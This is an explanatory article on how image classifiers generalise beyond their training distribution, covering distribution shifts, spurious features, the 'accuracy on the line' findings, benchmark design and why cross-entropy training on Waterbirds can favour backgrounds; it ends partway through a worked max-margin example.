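# Out-of-distribution generalisation of image classifiers and training objectives that use the structure of the data distribution

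## What it means to generalise beyond the training distribution

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Developers collect images with known labels (the training set), and a training procedure adjusts the program's numerical parameters (its weights) until its outputs mostly match those labels. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is a classifier's ability to give the right label to images from a different source or mixture than the training images, such as cartoons instead of photographs, scans from a new hospital, or cows on a beach. Classifiers often lose much of their accuracy on such images. Researchers have proposed many training objectives to reduce this drop, but they still disagree about whether these objectives work better than ordinary training and what evidence could settle the question.

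### Cross-entropy and empirical risk

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers, one per pixel in greyscale and three per pixel in colour. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) starts with a greyscale image of 2 × 2 pixels, or four numbers, and the classes cat, chicken and dog. A linear classifier computes a score for each class by multiplying each pixel value by a weight, summing the results and adding a constant, which takes 12 weights and 3 constants for the three classes. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Deep neural networks put many layers of calculation between the pixels and the scores, but they also use softmax as the last step.

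Cross-entropy loss measures how little probability the classifier gave to the true label. For one image x with label y it is

loss = −log p(y|x)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.105 when the right label gets a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when it gets 0.5, and 4.6 when it gets 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The loss reaches zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which softmax never produces from finite scores, so training can keep lowering the loss after every training image is classified correctly.

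Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to train. It looks for the weights that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

minimise (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the classifier. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. It estimates the risk, which is the expected loss over p(x, y), an idealised distribution that gives the probability of each pairing of image and label. ERM assumes that each training example is drawn independently from this distribution. Developers want a low risk but can compute only the empirical risk.

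### What a held-out test guarantees

A low training loss could come from memorising the training images, so developers hold some labelled images back and measure the error on those. If these images come from the same distribution as the training set, they form an in-distribution (ID) test set. Each classification is either right or wrong, so the standard deviation of the error rate measured on n test images is at most √(0.25/n). With 10,000 images, two standard deviations are at most one percentage point, so the true error rate will lie within a point of the measured one about 95% of the time. *Dive into Deep Learning* also gives Hoeffding's stricter bound, which holds for samples of any size and requires about 15,000 images for the same precision. Neither calculation depends on how the classifier works.

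That guarantee is strong but narrow. It requires fresh draws from the same distribution and a classifier chosen without looking at them, and it covers only the average error on further draws from that distribution. A classifier with a 5% error rate could still get every image wrong in a group that makes up 5% of the data. Sara Beery, a computer scientist who works on recognising species in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, told students at MIT in 2024 that training and test distributions never match in the real world. The distribution can change when snow falls, a manufacturer updates a sensor, or a once rare category becomes common.

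### Kinds of shift

The distribution p(x, y) factors into p(x)p(y|x), the probability of an image times the probability of each label given that image, or into p(y)p(x|y), the frequency of a class times the distribution of images within it. Covariate, label and concept shift each change one of these factors. Subpopulation and domain shift describe where the change comes from.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
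|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x), which images turn up | p(y\|x) | Training on photographs of cats and dogs, testing on cartoons of them |
| Label shift | p(y), how common each class is | p(x\|y) | Training on 1,000 equally frequent classes, then sorting everyday photographs, where some classes are far commoner |
| Concept shift | p(y\|x), which label an image should get | Often p(x) | The task changes from telling cats from dogs to telling white animals from black ones |
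| Subpopulation shift | The proportions of groups | The images within each group | Raccoons mostly by night in training, mostly by day in use |
| Domain shift | The source of the images | The list of classes | Chest X-rays from a hospital that supplied no training scans |

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital from cues such as a metal token visible on the scan, and it combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

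The categories overlap. Going from equal numbers of cats and dogs to nine dogs for every cat is both a label shift and a subpopulation shift, and a real change of domain usually mixes several kinds of shift. Wildlife cameras differ in background, angle, whether they use infrared at night, and which species walk past. On *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten data sets with realistic shifts, Beery reported that a score counting every species equally fell by about 16% on cameras absent from training.

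Under subpopulation shift, every kind of test image had some chance of appearing in the training set, so a training objective can give more weight to examples of the rare kinds. Domain shift may bring kinds of images that had no chance of appearing, and reweighting the training set can't make up for those missing examples.

None of the shifts in the table adds a new class. Suppose someone shows a fox to a classifier that knows only cats and dogs. No answer on its list is right, and the best response is to flag the image as unfamiliar. That task is OOD detection. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, contrast the fox with a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, where the right response is still "dog". Giving that answer is OOD generalisation. A detector that flags the raincoat picture as unusual may have done its job perfectly, and the dog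 still has no label. (Terminology varies here: Tamang and colleagues use "concept shift" for the arrival of new classes.)

### Two rules with the same score

A classifier with a low ID error can fail elsewhere if it relies on a spurious feature, or shortcut, which predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in other data. Suppose the task is to tell cows from camels, with equally many of each. In 90% of the training images the background agrees with the label, with cows on grass and camels on sand. The animal's shape also gives the right label in 90% of images. In the other 10%, the animal is half hidden or far away, and its outline looks like that of the other species. Background is a spurious feature here, while shape is the core feature, which determines the label wherever people use the classifier.

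A rule that uses only the background and a rule that uses only the shape both have 90% accuracy. If each assigns 90% confidence to its answers, they also have the same cross-entropy loss, 0.33, so an ID test set of any size will not distinguish them by accuracy or loss. Suppose the rules are then applied in a place where the background agrees with the label in only 10% of images. The table adds a rule that uses both cues equally, on the assumption that the two kinds of error occur independently.

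| Rule | ID accuracy | ID loss | Accuracy after the shift | Loss after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 90% | 0.33 | 10% | 2.08 |
| Shape only | 90% | 0.33 | 90% | 0.33 |
| Both cues | 90% | 0.18 | 50% | 0.97 |

The background rule and the shape rule have the same training loss, so something other than the loss has to determine which one is learned. The rule that uses both cues is no more accurate than the others on the training distribution, but its loss is lower because it is 99% confident where the cues agree and gives even odds where they conflict. ERM with unlimited data would therefore select it over the shape rule, even though it does no better than chance after the shift. OOD detection would be little help, since cows on sand made up a tenth of the cow pictures in training and are therefore familiar.

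D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) draw the same distinction in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. When the spurious feature carries information that the core feature lacks, the best ID classifier has to use it, and they call the resulting failure structural. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph doesn't show. When the core feature would have been enough by itself, they call the problem underspecification. Many classifiers then reach the same ID error, and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. They argue that underspecification is common in perception, where the relevant part of the image usually determines the label.

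In one experiment, 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-classification network, were trained on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the initial weights and other random parts of training. Their accuracy on the ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Accuracy also varied more on altered images than on ordinary ones in a set of 30 larger networks, which all started from weights learned on a much bigger image collection.

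The seed explains some of the differences between the copies, but not most of the damage. All 50 copies lost more than half of their accuracy on pixelated images, and a spread of 2.4 points is small compared with a drop of 56. The cause of the shared drop must be something the copies had in common.

Geirhos and colleagues divide those common factors into the network's architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation procedure, and call their joint effect the inductive bias. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and moons in the other two corners. Shape, location or the number of white pixels alone would have been enough to solve the task. The network used location. It did well on new images with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing once the researchers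 broke the link between location and label. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same small filters at every position. Researchers have used images of birds on mismatched scenery to study the harder question of why ordinary training on photographs tends to favour the background.

### Density

The loss function is the factor that the rest of this subject tries to change, and much of what one can add to it concerns density. The density p(x) is how much probability a distribution places near a given image x. The density within a class, p(x|y), does the same for images of that class alone. A cow on a beach has a low p(x|cow) in most collections, since few cow pictures look like that. Bayes' rule connects the two to the classifier's output:

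p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Cross-entropy training fits the left-hand side directly. The density of the images affects training only by determining how often each kind of image appears in the average loss, so common kinds count for more.

The data distribution has a density close to zero over nearly all of the space of possible images. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a usual input size, consists of 150,528 numbers. If each can take 256 values, there are more than 10^362,000 possible images. Choosing the numbers at random produces static. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels mostly show the same surface under the same light, so they have similar values, and one can predict much of the image from the rest. A picture of a cow can vary with the animal's pose, the weather, the distance and so on, but these factors are far fewer than the 150,528 numbers that could vary independently. Photographs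 therefore occupy a thin, winding region of pixel space.

A classifier assigns a label to every possible input, but the training loss barely constrains the label where the training distribution has almost no density. Geirhos and colleagues point out that standard networks classify certain abstract patterns as "guitar" with high certainty, though no person would.

### What else an objective can use

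ERM treats the training set as a single collection of labelled images, but developers often know more about its structure. If someone has recorded the background of each image, an objective can compute the loss separately for each group, such as cows on sand, and minimise the worst of these losses instead of the average. If the images come from several domains, it can favour rules that hold in all of them. It can also require the predicted label to stay constant under small changes to the pixels, since these don't change what the image shows. With an estimate of the input density, it can give more weight to typical images or to rare ones. It can also use unlabelled images from the new distribution, which show what styles and backgrounds to expect. Another option is to train a full model of each class, p(x|y), which has to account for the whole image and not only the feature that most easily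 separates the classes.

None of these can work on every shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the extreme case, in which the images stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. No method could predict this from the training data, or even detect it from unlabelled test images. A milder shift can do similar harm to the cow-and-camel classifier. If fog hides the animals while the backgrounds remain as reliable as before, the shape rule drops to 50% accuracy, the background rule stays at 90%, and an objective that suppressed the background would do worse than ERM.

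Each objective therefore assumes something about which shifts will occur. Minimising the worst group's loss assumes that the proportions of the recorded groups will change, and helps little if the shift involves a feature nobody recorded. Learning from several hospitals assumes that the next one will differ from them in roughly the way they differ from each other. Training against tiny changes in pixel values assumes that the changes will be tiny, and Beery thought it would probably do little against a printed sticker designed to fool the classifier. Collecting broader training data, the main alternative to new objectives, also relies on an assumption, namely that the new images will resemble something in the larger collection. A good result on one shift supports the assumption for that shift, but the objective may not be the reason for the result. Across many models, OOD accuracy closely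 follows ID accuracy, so a method can score higher on shifted images simply by producing a better classifier overall.

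## Retesting ImageNet classifiers on new images

The evidence that OOD accuracy follows ID accuracy grew out of a concern about test set reuse. By 2019, researchers had spent most of a decade comparing classifiers on the same ImageNet test images and keeping whichever scored higher, so a classifier's score on those images was no longer guaranteed to be an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on new ones. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked how much of the progress was real by building a second test set, now called ImageNetV2, and running the existing classifiers on it.

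### A second test set from the same recipe

The researchers copied the original procedure as closely as they could. They searched Flickr, the photo-hosting site that ImageNet's makers had used, and took only pictures uploaded in a similar period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw grids of 48 candidate pictures for a class and selected the ones that showed it. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also included some of the original test images, so the researchers could choose new pictures with a similar spread of selection frequencies, ten for each of the 1,000 classes. They then removed wrongly labelled pictures by hand.

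Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images. The best classifier dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that popularised deep learning in computer vision, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. Sampling error with 10,000 images explains about one point of the drop.

If years of tuning to the old test images had caused the drop, the newest classifiers should have lost the most. They lost slightly less than the old ones. A straight line summarised the results well:

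new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old images came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. The ranking barely changed, with the top classifier slipping to third and AlexNet staying at 64th. So the progress was real, although Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could have lowered every classifier's accuracy on the new images by the same amount without changing the ranking.

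Recht et al. suspected that the drop in accuracy came mainly from how they had chosen the images. They drew three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels, and changed only the rule for picking images.

| Rule for picking images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
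| Highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The 14-point gap between the top and bottom rows is about as large as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet and its close imitators. But selection frequency can't be the full explanation, because classifiers did much worse on the matched set than on the original test images, which had a slightly lower average selection frequency (0.71).

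### Why the ranking survived

Recht and colleagues offer a small mathematical model of how accuracy could fall so far without reshuffling the classifiers. Give each image a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and suppose that the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability: Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

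accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

The inverse function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, removes the outer Φ and leaves an expression that is linear in s. Probit accuracies on two test sets are both linear in s, so they are linear in each other:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

The slope u depends on how varied the difficulties are in each set, and v on how much harder the new set is on average. If the difficulties are equally varied in both sets, u is 1 and every classifier falls by the same amount on the probit scale. The measured falls are nearly equal, at 0.36 for the best classifier, 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.32 for Fisher vectors, a method from before deep learning whose accuracy fell from 35.1% to 24.1%.

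They call this an illustration, not the true explanation. It assumes a single scale of difficulty for all classifiers, so a more skilled classifier is more likely to label any given image correctly.

### Test sets that change the images on purpose

ImageNetV2 was an attempt to keep the distribution fixed. Other test sets for ImageNet classifiers alter something deliberately.

| Test set | What it contains |
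|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | The ordinary test images with added noise, blur, fog, compression and other corruptions, at five strengths |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs from 200 classes, all of which a ResNet-50 got wrong |
| ImageNet-R | 200 classes shown as paintings, cartoons, sculptures, toys and so on |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches of all 1,000 classes |
| ObjectNet | Photographs of objects in a variety of scenes, with 113 classes that ImageNet shares |

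In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Their results on ImageNet-A show why scores on such datasets should be read with caution. Classifiers with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 got close to 0.5% of the ImageNet-A images right, which is the rate for guessing among 200 classes. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. The trend changes at ResNet-50 because the images were chosen based on that model's mistakes.

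### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how far the straight-line pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests. In each experiment, they trained all the models on one distribution, tested them on that distribution and a second one, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. Both axes used the probit scale, which stretches the ends, so the step from 98% to 99% takes up as much room as the step from 50% to 61%.

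The points fell close to a straight line in most of the plots. The table gives R², the share of the variation in one accuracy that a straight line explains. CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of small images in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.2 and CINIC-10 are later datasets with the same classes.

| Training data | Shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 0.991 | 949 |
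| CIFAR-10 | The same images with fog added | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Existing theory bounded the gap between the two accuracies but did not predict a linear relationship between them. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or using as little as 1% of the training images changed both accuracies but kept them on the same line.

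The linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy did not hold in every test. On Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The relationship also failed on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, and on a version of the wildlife data with a different split between training and test images. Wildlife models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those that were not, but on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, pretrained models followed the same line as the others.

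### Effective robustness

To tell a gain in robustness from a mere move up the line, Taori and colleagues fit a curve β to ordinary models, which predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, and measure the distance from it:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

Taori and colleagues fit β on a stretched scale similar to the probit, but the straight line for ImageNetV2 is accurate enough for an example. Suppose an ordinary classifier gets 82% on ImageNet and 70.8% on ImageNetV2, exactly on the line. A new training method changes these to 80% and 71%. The line now predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on ImageNetV2, so the effective robustness is 2.4 points. Of these, 2.2 come from the lower prediction and only 0.2 from higher accuracy on the new images. Taori and colleagues call the 0.2-point gain relative robustness, and argue that a useful method needs both effective and relative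 robustness to be positive.

Of the models tested, 86 had been trained or designed specifically for robustness. These had little or no effective robustness on new photographs. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated only weakly with robustness to artificial corruptions (0.24) and almost not at all with resistance to tiny adversarial changes (−0.05). Models trained against such adversarial changes had 6.7 points of effective robustness on neighbouring video frames, but their relative robustness there averaged −8.5 points, so an ordinary classifier would have classified more frames correctly.

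The main exception was training on far more data, which brought one or two points in several cases but did not always help. A network trained on 300 million images ended up 0.23 points below the prediction. The special methods did better on ImageNet-R. A combination of two techniques that distort the training images scored 11.2 points above the prediction there, and one adversarially trained model scored 22.7 points above it while also gaining 5.7 points of relative robustness.

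The evidence available in 2020 and 2021 suggested that anyone who wanted better OOD accuracy should simply build a better ordinary classifier, though Miller and colleagues said it was unclear whether that was the only way or the best one. Taori and colleagues had no ImageNet models trained to minimise the worst group's loss or trained with methods designed for several domains, so their conclusions don't cover those objectives.

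### Test sets without a harmful shift

The line is hard to reconcile with the view that classifiers rely on spurious features. A classifier that exploits the background should gain ID accuracy and lose OOD accuracy, which would make the line slope downwards or break it up. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such patterns on some real data sets when they compared a more diverse selection of models. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argued that most of the test sets contain no harmful change in the spurious correlation, and so can't reveal whether a classifier depends on that correlation.

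They derive a necessary and sufficient condition for a shift to reveal that dependence. An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition in words. Under this condition, the spurious correlation must reverse outside the training distribution, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

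A small calculation shows why "weak enough" is needed. Suppose each picture of a cow or a camel is described by two numbers, one for the animal's shape and one for the background. Both average +1 for cows and −1 for camels, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that uses only the sign of the shape number is right Φ(1) = 84% of the time, while one that uses the sign of the two numbers' sum is right 92% of the time. If the background average changes to a for cows and −a for camels, the second classifier's accuracy becomes Φ((1 + a)/√2).

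| Background average for cows, a | Shape only | Shape plus background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 84% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 86% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 80% |
| −1 (reversed) | 84% | 50% |

At a = 0.5, the background is half as strong, and the classifier that uses it loses six points of accuracy. It is still the more accurate classifier on both test sets, so a plot of the two classifiers' accuracies slopes upwards. The order reverses only when a falls below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A researcher whose test set has a = 0.5 would conclude that relying on the background improves OOD accuracy. This is correct for that test set, but a poor guide to accuracy in a place where camels stand on grass.

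Salaudeen and colleagues found that most of the image data sets in WILDS and in DomainBed, another widely used benchmark collection, show the line and therefore fail the condition. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy for some of these data sets and for a similar collection of chest X-rays. It is 0.89 for Terra Incognita, which tests on wildlife-camera pictures from a new location, 0.86 for chest X-rays from a new hospital system, and 0.81 for PACS, which tests on sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons. By the same reasoning, ImageNetV2, which has one of the tightest lines on record, is nearly useless for detecting reliance on shortcuts.

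The well-specified tests they recommend come from events that naturally break a correlation, such as a pandemic. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with a detector for collapsed lungs that had learned to rely on chest tubes. Doctors insert the tube after diagnosis, so the patients who most need the detector don't yet have a tube. A test set in which most of the sick patients had already been treated would not reveal this fault.

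ERM often has the highest OOD accuracy on these benchmarks, which is a standard piece of evidence against special training objectives. If the argument is right, this result is evidence neither for nor against them, because a benchmark on which spurious features raise accuracy can't show whether an objective suppresses those features.

One can reply that a correlation isn't really spurious if it survives the move to a new hospital or continent, and that real-world test sets show which shifts actually occur. A missing line also doesn't always indicate a spurious correlation. Gaussian noise breaks the line on CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues trace this to how the noise changes the way pixel values vary together. The choice of models matters too. Miller and colleagues found no clear line on Camelyon17, but Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained 944 models on the same slides and found a positive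 correlation. They count any correlation above 0.3 as being on the line, a much looser standard than the R² values of 0.99 that gave the phenomenon its name.

### Subsets on which better classifiers do worse

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues answer the point about real-world data by taking the test sets apart. An average over a whole OOD test set can rise with ID accuracy even if the better classifiers do worse on a large part of it. Their method for finding such a part, OODSelect, starts by training hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same ID data and recording which OOD images each one gets right. It gives every image a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to

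minimise corr(ID accuracy, accuracy on the selected images) + λ(S − Σsⱼ)²

Here corr is the correlation across models, and the second term is a penalty that keeps the number of selected images near a chosen size S. The weights end up close to 0 or 1, so they effectively select a list of images. The researchers repeat the optimisation for many values of S. For each image data set, the table shows the largest subset on which the correlation was still −0.3 or lower.

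| Data set | OOD images | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (objects from four photo collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation was −0.60 on the 55,000 chest X-rays, compared with 0.86 on the full set. This is the only data set for which the share exceeds half. In the abstract published by the NeurIPS conference, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the line "can be" an artefact of pooling different kinds of images. In their preprint they wrote "is often", which fits the table less well.

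The negative correlation may be an artefact of the method. Even if skilled models had a slightly better chance than weak ones on every image, the weak models would do better on some of the tens of thousands of images by luck. Anyone who collected those images and measured the correlation on the same models would find it negative only because of how the images were chosen. ImageNet-A has already shown that selecting images by models' mistakes can distort a plot.

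As the main safeguard against lucky selection, the researchers used some models to choose the images and separate ones to measure the correlation. The negative correlations also appeared in the models that played no part in the selection, which luck wouldn't explain. Related networks might share quirks, so for the chest X-rays the researchers also kept whole model families apart, for instance selecting with ResNets and testing on vision transformers. This weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full set, and the images that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't produce the reversal. Subsets selected independently at different sizes also overlapped more than expected by chance.

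These checks make luck an unlikely explanation. They are also evidence against a single scale of difficulty, because skill that helped on every image would help on every subset.

These results leave the cause open. A spurious feature would produce the pattern, but so would wrong labels, because a better classifier is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. Hospitals may also differ in what they record as a finding, in which case a model that has learned one hospital's conventions well will disagree more with another's. The comparison with the most-misclassified images rules out uniformly hard or noisy images as the cause, but wrong labels and differing conventions are not quite the same thing. The content of the subsets gives some support to the spurious-feature explanation. In Terra Incognita, the selected images include half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the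 images left out show centred bobcats in daylight, much like the training set. In the X-rays, one group of conditions of the lung's lining had a prevalence of 68% in the subset and 61% overall, a real but modest difference. When the researchers asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart, the descriptions were inconsistent.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

All of these measurements require labelled OOD images, and a hospital that has just installed a classifier usually has only the scans. Several methods try to estimate accuracy from unlabelled images. One picks a confidence threshold on labelled ID data and takes the share of new images above it as the predicted accuracy. Another uses how often different models agree with each other, since their agreement on OOD data tends to be linearly related to their agreement on ID data. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared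 ten such methods in *ODP-Bench*, using 29 shifted data sets and 1,444 trained models. For each data set, they measured the rank correlation between predicted and true performance across models, and counted a method as effective if this exceeded 0.7.

Nine of the ten methods were effective on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the kind of test that earlier work had mostly used, but none was effective on the two wildlife-camera data sets. The methods didn't always do better on artificial shifts than on natural ones. Nine methods also worked on NICO++, a set of ordinary photographs grouped by background, while only four worked on the artificially corrupted images of ImageNet-C. The agreement method ranked the models almost perfectly on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.996, but its correlation on ImageNet-A was only 0.197.

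The worst results came from three data sets where the test images were the group on which classifiers do worst. At most one method was effective on each. On Waterbirds, a set of birds on mismatched backgrounds, one method's correlation with true accuracy was −0.96, so using it to choose a classifier would have meant choosing one of the worst. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the reason for the poor results. In a collection of celebrity portraits where most blond people are women, a classifier may confidently label a blond man as not blond, and a method that relies on confidence will treat that label as correct. To check whether small groups were themselves the problem, the researchers ran five of the methods separately on each class of PACS, where no strong spurious correlation defines the groups. The average correlations were still between 0.64 and 0.79.

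## Waterbirds and why minimising cross-entropy can select the background

Waterbirds, one of the data sets on which most of these label-free methods failed, is also a standard data set for studying why classifiers trained in the ordinary way rely on the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds, and every other species as a landbird. The backgrounds showed water (an ocean or a lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

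| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

(Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list the same four sizes but attach them to the wrong groups. Sagawa and colleagues' count of 56 waterbirds on land settles the order.)

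The dataset also has 1,199 validation images, for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and 5,794 test images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). In both sets, half the birds of each class are on the wrong background, so every group has enough images to measure its accuracy. To estimate ID accuracy, researchers weight the four group accuracies by the groups' shares of the training set.

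Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet on Waterbirds with ERM. It classified every training image correctly and had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. The average stays high because waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training distribution, so misclassifying 40% of them lowers the average by only half a percentage point. A classifier that used only the background would have 95% average accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy, so the network must have learned something about birds. Later papers report worst-group accuracies for ERM of up to 75%, depending on the tuning, so a fair comparison uses the baseline from the same paper as the method.

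### Fitting the majority and memorising the rest

With two classes, we can write the label y as +1 or −1 and have the classifier output a single score f(x), whose sign is the prediction. The margin m = y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right. Cross-entropy is then log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and an example's contribution to the weight update is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.007 at a margin of 5.

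At the start of training, all margins are near zero, so every image pulls about equally hard. On Waterbirds, 4,555 images favour the background rule and 240 oppose it, so the weights on background features grow quickly. If the majority images reach a margin of 5 and the minority images are misclassified with a margin of −5, the majority's total pull shrinks to about 30, while the minority's is about 238.

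Training now concentrates on the exceptions. The network could fit them by giving more weight to the bird, but a large network can also fit each one by associating its label with incidental details of the photograph, such as a particular twig or patch of glare. This corrects the prediction for that training image but helps with almost no others. Both solutions classify the whole training set correctly, and their losses can both approach zero.

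Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out which solution training approaches when the classifier is linear, with f(x) = w·x. They assumed that the data are linearly separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every training example right. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, then makes the weights grow without limit. Their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin solution:

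minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The reason is the exponential in the loss. If two examples have margins of 1 and 2, the first counts about 2.3 times as much as the second in the gradient. If all the weights are multiplied by ten, the first counts about 22,000 times as much. In the long run, only the examples with the smallest margins affect the direction of the weights, and training keeps increasing those margins.

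The weights approach the maximum-margin direction very slowly. After t steps, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, but the distance from that direction shrinks only like 1/log t. *Position* (2026) recounts that Lyu and Li later extended the result to homogeneous deep networks, where multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. ResNet-50 doesn't quite meet this condition, so the result is a guide to what happens on Waterbirds but doesn't strictly apply.

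### When memorising is cheaper

A small example shows how the maximum-margin solution can favour the background. Each image has a core feature equal to +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, a background feature equal to +4 for water and −4 for land, and a long list of noise values for its incidental details. Each image's noise has squared length 1,000 and is orthogonal to every other image's noise, so weights that use one image's noise don't affect the classifier's output on the others.

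Let s be the part of a majority image's margin that comes from the background, and let 1 − s be the part that comes from the bird. The majority images then have a margin of exactly 1 without any contribution from noise. This simplification is reasonable if there are thousands of majority images, since memorising that many would take a lot of weight on the noise. The weight on the bird is 1 − s, and the weight on the background is only s/4, because the background feature is four times as large as the bird feature.

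For a minority image the background counts the wrong way, so the two features give a margin of 1 − 2s. The noise has to supply the missing 2s, which adds (2s)²/1,000 to the squared weights. With n minority images, the total is

‖w‖² = (1 − s)² + s²/16 + 0.004ns²

and it is smallest when

s = 1 / (1.0625 + 0.004n)

A new image has new noise, which has no effect under the learned weights, so its margin is 1 − 2s if the background doesn't match the bird.

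| Minority images in training, n | Share from the background | Share from the bird | Margin of a new minority image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | −0.85 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.32 | −0.37 |
| 250 | 0.48 | 0.52 | +0.03 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 0.67 | +0.35 |

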